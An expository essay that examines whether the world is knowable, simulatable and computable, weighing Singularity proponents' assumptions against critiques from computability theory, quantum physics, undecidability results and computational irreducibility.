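# Can the world be fully simulated and calculated? The assumption behind the Singularity and its critics

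## What it means to call the world knowable, simulatable and computable

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines overtake human intelligence and then change the world faster than people can follow. Many accounts of it appear to assume that nature follows laws, that a computer can work out what those laws imply, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could therefore foresee and steer nearly everything. Critics have challenged this view with arguments from physics, mathematics, biology, philosophy and the social sciences. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the world is computable" can mean several things, some far easier to defend than others.

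### Who the Singularitarians are

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that the process would repeat. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that within thirty years humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and predicted the Singularity for 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, tried to build a movement to bring about the Singularity, and later became known for warning that superhuman machines could kill everyone.

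According to a note by Kurzweil, Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed the term to an activist who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Kurzweil's own definition is looser and covers anyone who understands the coming transformation and has reflected on what it means for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, records a still looser use, for anyone who predicts a Singularity. A broad definition best suits a question about assumptions, so here a Singularitarian is someone who expects machine intelligence far beyond the human level to transform the world quickly, and who usually wants to prepare for it.

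The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, rates one argument for a Singularity above the others. It supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter adds that physics will probably rule out an infinite number. The argument concerns machines that improve machines and doesn't start from a theory of the universe. Its only assumption about the world, which it leaves unstated, is that research never has to wait for an experiment. Claims about what the resulting machines could do need larger assumptions.

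### Laplace's intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave those larger assumptions their classic expression in an 1814 essay on probability. He imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as open to it as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

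Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, cite the passage as one source of the belief that a superintelligence could excel at anything. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks but remains bound by physical law. They also print the less often quoted lines that follow, in which Laplace says that the human mind tends towards such an intellect in its search for truth but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Creatures in that position need a theory of probability, which the rest of his book supplies. The passage also gives Laplace's imagined intellect no power to change anything.

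### What a computer can and cannot work out

Laplace's intellect can predict the future only if determinism is true, meaning that the complete state of the world at one moment, together with the laws, fixes every later state. A world can be lawful without being deterministic. The laws that govern a radioactive atom give the exact probability that it decays within the hour, and on one common reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in nature determines in advance whether it will. Physicists and philosophers still dispute whether the world is deterministic, but the dispute matters less here than one might expect, because a computer can calculate probabilities as well as certainties.

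Computability is a separate property with an exact definition. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current internal state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. A function is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input on its tape, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. For a quantity with endless decimals, such as a temperature, the machine must give an answer to any requested accuracy.

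A Turing machine is a simple device, but it can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. A single "universal" Turing machine can imitate all the others by reading their descriptions from its tape. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a universal computer could also simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy.

Turing also proved that there are well-defined questions no such machine can answer. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When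 D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong and no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when, as here, no single procedure always gives the right answer.

People may still be able to solve individual cases of an uncomputable problem. Kurzweil's example is the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with *n* internal states can write before it stops. No program can compute the answer for every *n*, but mathematicians have worked it out for some small ones.

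Undecidability places fewer limits on physical objects than it may seem to. Anyone can learn whether a laptop's program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. No general method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but this holds strictly only for machines with unlimited memory. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so without outside input it must eventually stop or repeat itself. An observer could in principle wait to see which, but no one could wait that long, so the obstacle for finite machines is time rather than undecidability.

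### Simulating, predicting and controlling

To simulate a system is to run a model of it step by step. To predict it is to say in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. To control it is to act so that it reaches or stays in a desired state. People easily confuse the three, as if a good simulation were enough to predict and control the system.

A flawless simulation of tomorrow is not a prediction if it takes two days to run. A simulation may also produce weather that looks natural for the season without matching any actual day. Heninger and Johnson note that such imitation is relatively easy for simple chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Being able to predict something is also different from being able to control it. Astronomers predict eclipses but do not control them, while a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without forecasting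 anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of hurricanes, whose damage a government could reduce by changing, decades ahead, the tax and insurance rules that subsidise holiday homes on the coast.

### Five claims in one assumption

The assumption that enough intelligence could know and steer nearly everything contains at least five claims.

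1. The world follows laws.
2. The laws are computable.
3. The computation is affordable: a machine could finish it with the time, energy and memory it has.
4. The data are obtainable: someone can measure the starting state accurately enough.
5. The result is enough to plan and act on.

A world can have deterministic laws that are not computable. Nobody thinks real rain works this way, but in an imaginary world it might rain in one town on day *n* exactly when the *n*th program in a numbered list of all programs eventually stops. That law determines the weather on every day, yet no procedure could forecast every day correctly, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

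Even if the familiar equations of physics govern the sky and a computer can solve them, the computation may still be far too large. A cubic metre of air holds roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and a program that followed each one would not finish by tomorrow or any other useful date. Forecasters avoid this problem by coarse-graining, which means replacing the molecules with averages, such as temperature and pressure over large blocks of air.

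That makes the computation feasible, but the data may be missing, perhaps because no instrument measured the moisture over the sea upwind this morning. Existing measurements are usually enough to forecast tomorrow's weather, but beyond about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the local climate record.

Even a perfect forecast does not always let people prevent damage. If hail is certain to fall at three in the afternoon, a driver can put the car in a garage, but a fruit grower with forty hectares and no nets cannot protect the crop.

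People can also act successfully when they cannot predict events in detail. A grower who insures the crop every year relies only on how often hail fell in past decades. Much of the dispute over the Singularity is about how accurate a prediction must be to be useful, and the answer differs from task to task.

### What the proponents claim

Hutter explicitly assumes, without argument, "that everything in nature can be calculated by a Turing machine", including the human mind and body. He therefore takes the world to be lawful and computable. He does not claim that anyone could carry out the computation in practice, since the computer he has in mind is a theoretical one of sufficient power. He also remarks that the premise simplifies his discussion but is "seldom essential", and that one could weaken it. This is plausible because he writes about societies of software minds in virtual worlds,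 which need programs that reproduce minds and some kind of surroundings, but not a program that reproduces the Earth.

Kurzweil argues for computability, which Hutter assumes, though his argument is about the brain. He reasons that the brain consists of matter and energy, that these follow natural laws, that mathematics can describe those laws, and that algorithms can simulate mathematics "to any degree of precision". He concludes that some algorithm can simulate human thought. The premise that algorithms can simulate mathematics is too strong, because the halting problem is a mathematical problem that no algorithm can solve, as Kurzweil explains in the same part of the book. He needs the narrower premise that the mathematics in the laws of nature is computable, which is the point in dispute.

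Kurzweil's claims concern a single brain and allow for some error. He thinks 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to emulate the workings of a human brain. He calculates that if neurons proved a thousand times more complex than current models, growth in computing power would make up the difference in about nine years. In his view, a copy of a person would be good enough if it resembled the original as closely as that person resembles themselves a minute later.

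Kurzweil accepts major limits on calculating the world at large. Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that even the simplest rules can produce irreducibly complex behaviour, and Kurzweil agrees that for most computational processes nobody can learn the outcome without running every step. There is usually no shortcut, he writes, because the universe already runs as fast as it can. He also describes processes in the brain as chaotic and not fully predictable, and finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy. His boldest claims are about what computation will achieve. He writes that it will "ultimately drive everything that is important", and the jacket of his book lists the end of ageing, pollution and hunger among the consequences. None of these predictions follows from the computability of a brain, and Kurzweil supports them chiefly with growth curves.

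Yudkowsky's *Principles* describe the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event triggered by technology, which commits a Singularitarian to something like a lawful world. None of the four principles that define "Singularitarian" mentions computability. They even allow for the view that predicting anything beyond the Singularity is pointless, because a dog or a Neanderthal could not have done it either. Yudkowsky does assert that the Singularity would be overwhelmingly powerful. He compares the forces it would release, relative to the differences between individual humans, to a tidal wave washing across a pond.

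In a later essay, Yudkowsky went further about how little data a superintelligence would need, claiming that it would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple. Yet according to a hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, he and his co-author Nate Soares also accept that accurately predicting the physical world may require experiments.

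Hutter, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky thus do not predict omniscience in these texts, though critics sometimes write as if such authors did. Heninger and Johnson report a common, implicit assumption that a superintelligence's power will be practically unbounded, but they name nobody who holds it. On his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, including that intelligence can expand without limit. Kurzweil, however, accepts that physics limits computation, though he puts the limit trillions of trillions of times above present civilisation. Hutter devotes a section to the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound.

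Some claims are looser. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) quotes a futurologist, Pearson, who says AI could become "billions of times smarter" than people, although he does not say what that would mean for foresight. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a more modest claim that is harder to refute. The commenter argues that an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, cooperating and each running at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient but would show how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Kelly grants that nothing in the composition of the universe seems to rule out a machine as smart as a person.

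### The main lines of criticism

Some critics, including the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that the laws of physics are computable and argue that nature, or at least the human mind, includes processes that no Turing machine can reproduce. Wolfram's argument does not dispute computability, but it rules out a shortcut, so a machine may have to compute every step. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* also objects to the amount of computation required. Its example is Waymo's self-driving cars, for which an accurate simulation of a police officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain. Researchers who study chaos point out that even small measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast.

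Philosophers who follow Hubert Dreyfus argue that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of relevance that no one can write out as rules. Some theoretical biologists argue that living systems keep producing possibilities nobody could have listed in advance, so a planner has no fixed set of outcomes to calculate over. Social scientists add that people respond to predictions about themselves and may make those predictions wrong by doing so. Other critics object that reasoning cannot replace experiments, and that many experiments can go no faster than the cells, materials or patients in them react.

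## Whether the laws of physics can be computed

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the exact form of the claim that the laws of nature are computable. Mathematicians have tested it by looking for physical systems that no computer could simulate.

### The thesis in its two versions of 1985

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, expected universal computers to be "as powerful in their computational capacities as any physically realizable system can be", and therefore able to simulate any physical system. His conditions were that information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate, and that space has a finite number of dimensions.

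The physicist David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, proposed a stronger principle in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). It states that a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. In each step of such a machine, only a finite part of it moves, following a finite rule. The simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish the machine's outputs from those of the real system. Where outcomes are random, their probabilities must match.

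A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics, the physics of Newton and Maxwell, because a ball can be at any of a continuum of positions, while the possible finite inputs to a Turing machine form only a countable list. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any system whose quantum states need only finitely many dimensions to describe. This computer can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) points out that a person could imitate it, very inefficiently, by multiplying matrices with pen and paper.

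Most people who ask whether the world is computable would accept a simulation of any desired accuracy instead of a perfect one. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir call the claim that a Turing machine can produce such a simulation the "bold" thesis. They distinguish it from a "super-bold" thesis, which adds that the machine could answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire infinite future. Several arguments against the computability of nature apply only to the super-bold thesis.

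### How finite information makes a world computable

Turing's student Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that any world meeting conditions much like Wolfram's is computable. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, is a simple world of this kind. It is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

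Life meets all of Gandy's conditions. The same rule applies everywhere and at every step. Each cell has two states, so a finite region holds finite information. Effects spread by at most one cell per step. At the start only finitely many cells are alive, and empty regions stay empty until live cells reach their edges. A program can therefore run Life with a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries, one for each possible state of a cell and its eight neighbours.

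Gandy's proof, which Arrighi and Dowek restate, shows that any world that meets the conditions can be described as something like Life. The proof divides space into cubes. Because information has a finite density, each cube has finitely many possible states. Because information has a finite speed, a cube's next state depends on finitely many nearby cubes. Because the laws are the same everywhere and always, one finite table covers every cube at every step. A program that applies the table repeatedly can compute the state of the world after any number of steps.

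Each condition is necessary. If the laws could vary from place to place, cell number *i* might change state if program number *i* eventually stops, and stay the same otherwise. Anyone who looked at the cells could then read off the answers to the halting problem. Arrighi and Dowek give a similar counterexample for each of the other conditions.

Real physics does not meet Gandy's conditions, because even a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information, has a continuum of states. Arrighi and Dowek replace his density condition with the requirement that a measurement on a finite region has only finitely many possible results. They also exclude states described by uncomputable numbers, and with these changes they prove a quantum version of the theorem. The extra conditions matter because, as the physicist Michael Nielsen noticed, the textbook postulates of quantum theory allow a process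 that flips a bit if and only if a given program eventually stops. The general framework of quantum theory therefore does not guarantee computability, and whether the thesis holds depends on which processes occur in nature.

Some physical evidence supports a finite density of information. Deutsch cites a result from black hole thermodynamics that a region with surface area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere of radius one metre, this is about 10 to the power of 5 × 10⁶⁹ states, far more than any computer could list.

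### How well known physics fits

A function of continuous quantities is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy, given sufficiently accurate input. Addition meets this definition even for two numbers whose digits no program can generate, because the program only has to add the digits it is given. Copeland and Shagrir use this definition to answer the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who objected that most quantities in a continuous world are uncomputable.

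By this standard, Copeland and Shagrir find that the known laws of physics are largely computable. The mathematician Ning Zhong proved that the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is computable for a single particle. John Baez had proved a similar result in 1983 for any number of electrically charged particles, according to *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (Pratt, 2008), a post on a mailing list for logicians.

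These proofs do not cover all of nature, and physicists still have no agreed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics. An experiment could not refute the thesis directly, because nobody can try all of the infinitely many programs that might simulate a puzzling system. Deutsch compares the thesis with the conservation of energy, which scientists test by checking whether their well-confirmed theories obey it. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether the thesis is true.

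### What randomness changes

A computer can calculate how likely a radioactive atom is to decay, but if the decay is truly random, no computer can predict whether a particular atom will.

The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. Copeland and Shagrir note that, on a strict reading, the bold thesis is therefore false if nature contains a source that could produce random bits for ever. A program can reproduce a finite record, such as which of a thousand atoms decayed, by storing the list and printing it, but nobody could have written that program beforehand except by luck.

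Deutsch's version of the thesis requires only that a simulation give the right probabilities. A Turing machine with a supply of random bits can come as close as desired to the probabilities of any random process with finitely many outcomes. It can therefore simulate a typical history of the atoms, though it cannot predict the actual one.

How much quantum randomness limits prediction depends on what is being predicted. In a sample of 10²⁰ radioactive atoms, about half decay within one half-life, and the actual number typically differs from half by about five billion, or one part in ten billion. A superintelligence could therefore forecast the sample's total radioactivity almost perfectly, but it would be no better than anyone else at guessing which atom will decay next.

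### A wave that no program can compute

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave in three-dimensional space whose shape is computable at the start but no longer computable one unit of time later. The wave obeys the ordinary wave equation, which also describes sound.

The example depends on how waves focus. Suppose the air starts at rest, and its extra pressure *f*(*r*) depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. If sound travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the extra pressure at the centre at time *t* is *f*(*t*) + *t* · *f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The later pressure therefore depends on the slope of the initial pressure, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope. Boche and Pohl (2022) study circuits as well as waves in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*,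 and regard calculating slopes as an important practical problem that no Turing machine can solve in general.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them side by side, and list the ones that stop in the order in which they stop. Let *a*(*n*) be the number of the *n*th program on the list. Then build the initial wave by adding infinitely many ripples, the *n*th of which is

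2^(−*a*(*n*)) · 2^(−*n*) · sin(2ⁿ(*r* − 1)),

and fade the whole wave out smoothly near the centre.

The *n*th ripple is never higher than 2^(−*n*), so a program can compute the initial wave to any desired accuracy from the early ripples alone. But at *r* = 1, the *n*th ripple has a slope of 2^(−*a*(*n*)), and these slopes add up to a number whose *k*th binary digit is 1 exactly when program *k* eventually stops. Since *f*(1) is zero, this number is also the pressure at the centre at time 1, and a program that could compute it would solve the halting problem. The pressure can't be computed because some programs with low numbers stop very late. Their ripples are almost invisible in the initial wave but contribute a great deal to the later peak.

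Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, replied that the result depends on what information the computer receives. They proved that a machine can compute the later wave if it receives approximations to the initial slopes as well as the initial heights. The same holds if the measure of how close two waves are includes their slopes. In the construction above, no program can compute the initial slopes. The uncomputable information is therefore already in the initial wave and only later appears in its height.

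Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, thinks it very unlikely that an engineer could use such a wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Nobody can prepare the exact wave, because measurements can confirm only finitely many of its properties. Preparing a series of waves with increasingly accurate heights doesn't help, because a wave with a tiny error in height can have a large error in slope, so the results may not converge. The results would converge if the slopes were also increasingly accurate, but no program could compute which slopes to prepare.

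In real air, the example would fail much earlier. If one unit of distance is a metre, the 27th ripple already has a wavelength shorter than the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions, and at that scale the wave equation no longer describes air. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whose views Copeland and Shagrir discuss, likewise thought that such a complicated initial condition was unlikely to arise naturally. He still concluded from the example that physical processes do not automatically preserve computability.

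### Computers that would outdo a Turing machine

Other researchers have looked for physical devices that could compute what no Turing machine can, a possibility called hypercomputation. The best-developed proposals use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, whose equations permit spacetimes in which one traveller lives through an infinite amount of time, all of it in the past of another person who has lived through only a finite amount.

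Copeland and Shagrir describe how such a spacetime could solve the halting problem. An observer writes down "never stops" and sends off a computer to run a given program, with instructions to signal if the program stops. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the answer to "stops". After an hour on the observer's clock, the computer has had an infinite amount of time, so the written answer is correct.

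The logician István Németi and his colleagues propose doing this near a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that gravity could raise the signal's energy enough to destroy the observer. Németi's group and others have suggested ways round this problem, and *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (Wüthrich, 2014) adds a quantum protocol for the communication. The computer would also need unlimited memory, and so apparently unlimited matter and energy. Nobody has built such a device or found a natural one.

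A discovery of this kind would refute the physical Church-Turing thesis, but it might not disappoint Singularitarians. Deutsch points out that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, someone could in principle use the system to compute that function. Ordinary computers could not simulate such a world, but a superintelligence could use such systems to build better computers.

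### Undecidable questions about computable systems

Physicists have also proved that some questions about physical systems are undecidable. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle that bounces between flat and parabolic mirrors so that its path carries out the steps of a universal Turing machine. No algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter a certain region, even if the starting position is known exactly.

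A computer can still work out where the particle will be after any given number of rounds. The undecidable question is whether it will *ever* reach the region. Moore's system is also highly idealised, because the particle's position has to encode the whole memory of a computer. Pitowsky calculated that a useful prediction *k* rounds ahead requires measuring the particle's starting position to an accuracy of 2^(−(*k*+1)). In a square one metre wide, predicting 115 rounds ahead would require an accuracy finer than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail.

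The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy level to the next, and it strongly affects the material's properties. A material is "gapped" if there is a definite next level and "gapless" if a continuous range of energies begins immediately above the lowest. In a 2015 paper in *Nature*, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles in an infinite two-dimensional lattice and determine in every case whether the lattice is gapped. They built a Turing machine into the forces, so that the gap depends on whether the machine stops.

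A large enough computer could calculate the energy levels of any one finite lattice. But the result still affects finite samples, because a growing lattice can appear gapless up to some enormous size and then become gapped. No program can compute that size in general, so a scientist who simulates larger and larger samples has no general rule for when to stop. "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes its model as highly artificial and leaves open whether the result extends to more natural materials.

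Such results rule out the super-bold thesis for these idealised systems, but not the bold one. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes this kind of undecidability as routine, because the state of such a system at any given time remains a computable function of its initial state. The undecidable questions concern an infinite future, whereas an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand for a hundred years is asking about a finite period.

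Undecidability limits how certain a scientist can be of having found the best theory. According to *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013), the most concise formulation of the laws of nature is uncomputable. A superintelligence might keep finding shorter theories that fit all its data, but it would have no general method for proving that it had found the shortest.

### The argument that the universe cannot be a simulation

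Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability. They suppose that a final theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences from them. They also suppose that the theory is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. They then apply three theorems from mathematical logic:

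- Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency.
- Alfred Tarski proved that no such system can define truth for all the statements in its own language.
- Gregory Chaitin proved that such a system can establish only a limited amount about the complexity of particular strings of digits, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints the string.

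Faizal and colleagues infer that some physical facts, perhaps including the detailed states of black holes, cannot be computed by any algorithm. To account for these facts, they add to physics a "truth predicate", in effect a collection of truths that no program could list. They conclude that the universe is definitely not a simulation, because a simulation runs an algorithm and would leave these truths out.

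The Game of Life shows why the conclusion does not follow. Life can run a universal computer, and a formal theory of Life can satisfy all the argument's conditions on axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. If the theory is sound, some starting patterns survive for ever without the theory being able to prove it. If the argument were valid, no computer could run Life, but any phone can. The program looks up each cell's next state in a table and never has to determine whether the pattern will survive for ever.

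*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment written as a personal project, uses the same example. The point has been standard since Turing, whose universal machine can run every program even though no machine can decide for every program whether it will halt. To show that a computer could not simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one physical state to the next requires evaluating an uncomputable function. The theorems they cite do not provide it.

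Faizal and colleagues are also wrong to treat undecidable phenomena as empirical support for their truth predicate, because undecidability is a property of an infinite class of questions. For a single material, either the program that prints "gapped" or the program that prints "gapless" gives the right answer, so no measurement on one material could reveal an uncomputable truth. They also overstate Chaitin's theorem when they write that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. The sentence "*n* = *n*" can be made arbitrarily complex by choosing a long enough random number for *n*, but it still has a one-line proof.

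This shows only that incompleteness does not settle whether the universe is computable or whether it is a simulation.

### Whether human insight goes beyond computation

Faizal and colleagues also rely on an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and Penrose later developed. Suppose that a formal system F captured everything a mathematician could prove. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The mathematician can supposedly see that G is true, so F did not capture the mathematician's abilities. Lucas and Penrose conclude that human understanding is not computation.

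The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. People have no guarantee that a system as complicated as their own reasoning is consistent, and they sometimes believe contradictory things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also asked why a computer should have to work within one fixed formal system when nobody demands this of human mathematicians. A computer could make informal guesses, adopt new axioms and sometimes be wrong, as people do.

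Penrose also needs a physical process that would let the brain do something uncomputable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the brain uses the collapse of quantum states, which Penrose suspects is not computable. If they were right, Hutter's assumption that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature would be false, and so would Kurzweil's premise that algorithms can simulate the physics of the brain. No experiment has yet found an uncomputable process in the brain or anywhere else.

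## What a complete simulation would cost a machine inside the world

If everything in nature is computable, some program could simulate the whole world. Running the program would still take time, energy and memory, and a machine inside the world would have to get all three from the world it was simulating.

### How much the universe could compute

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

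The limit on operations comes from a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system whose average energy is *E* above its lowest possible level can pass through at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) fully distinguishable states per second. Flipping a bit takes a system from one such state to another, so a computer's energy limits its speed. Lloyd took the density of matter to be about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and the age of the universe to be about 10¹⁰ years, which makes the visible region about 10¹⁰ light years in radius. By *E* = *mc*², the matter in that region has an energy of about 10⁶⁸ joules, enough for about 10¹⁰² operations per second. Over the roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds since the Big Bang, that is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2 and π, which hardly change the exponent.

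The number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. Lloyd calculated that the matter in the universe could store the most bits, about 10⁹⁰, if all of it turned into radiation. Gravity might raise the limit to 10¹²⁰ bits, but he cautioned that a firm figure would require a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not have. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers built by 2001 held 10²¹ bits and had performed about 10³¹ operations in the previous two years. A trillion times as many operations would fall short of the universe's total by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰.

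### Why 299 particles are too many

An exact description of a quantum system can exceed even these large limits. Some particles have two states, such as electrons, whose spin can point up or down. If each particle were always in one state or the other, *n* bits would describe *n* particles. But quantum particles can be in a combination of all the possible arrangements at once, so an exact description needs a number for each arrangement. Two particles have four arrangements (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ.

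Fifty particles therefore need about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill roughly 18 petabytes at ordinary computing precision. The list outgrows Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits at 299 particles (90/log₁₀ 2 ≈ 298.97), even if each number takes up only one bit. At 128 bits per number, 292 particles are already too many. If gravity could store 10¹²⁰ bits, 399 particles would still be too many at one bit per number. A single molecule of insulin has nearly 800 atoms, and each atom has far more than two possible states.

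This calculation applies to a method that can store any state the particles might be in. Many actual states are simpler. If the particles are independent, two numbers for each particle are enough, and chemists can often treat distant parts of a molecule as nearly independent. A program can also save memory by recalculating the numbers as needed, but then the running time grows exponentially instead.

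### What a quantum computer changes

A quantum computer avoids the long list because its parts can be in the same kind of combined state, so 299 qubits can represent 299 two-state particles. Lloyd cites proofs that such a machine can efficiently simulate any quantum system whose parts interact locally. The machine needs only as much memory as the system itself, and a number of operations proportional to the time simulated. He expects this to hold for quantum gravity too, once a theory exists.

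However, measuring the qubits gives the user only one outcome, a string of 299 ups and downs, rather than the 2²⁹⁹ numbers. Estimating how likely different outcomes are requires many runs. The simulator also has to be as large as the thing it simulates. Even at one qubit per molecule, which is far too few, a cubic metre of air would need about 10²⁵ qubits.

Lloyd's estimates for the universe as a whole are therefore also minimum requirements for simulating it. A quantum computer that simulated everything since the Big Bang would need at least 10⁹⁰ bits and 10¹²⁰ operations, which is all that the matter in the universe can supply. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, also starts from the link between information and energy, and argues that it is nearly impossible that people are living in a simulation. Such an argument can rule out only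 computers that obey physics like ours, which would include a superintelligence built on Earth.

### Processes without a shortcut

A machine without the resources to simulate every particle might instead use a formula that gives the result directly. Astronomers can use such a formula to calculate where a planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years without working through the years in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists.

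His best-known example, Rule 30, works on a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above or its right-hand neighbour is black, the new cell gets the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it copies the left-hand neighbour. If the first row has a single black cell, the colours in that cell's column start black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in the sequence. No known method of finding the column's colour in the millionth row takes much less computation than working out the earlier rows, which contain about a trillion cells.

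Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question. The evidence for irreducibility in general is firmer. Some equally simple rules, such as Rule 110, can run any computer program, so a shortcut that always worked for them would speed up every computation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems cannot be solved much faster than known programs solve them, which rules out a universal shortcut.

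Wolfram's essay *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) applies the idea to machine learning. He answers the title question with a firm no, because AI systems are themselves computations and cannot systematically outrun other equally sophisticated computations. He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a system of cells like Rule 30, to continue a pattern from its first half. The network succeeded where the pattern was simple, but its results were only vaguely right where the pattern was complicated. A network he trained to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity failed in much the same way.

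These experiments are weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because a larger network or a different design might have found one. Wolfram reports sudden improvements during training and cannot rule out more. His general claim also rests on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis. He disputes that AI could solve everything in science, but he expects it to be useful for much of it. He argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort.

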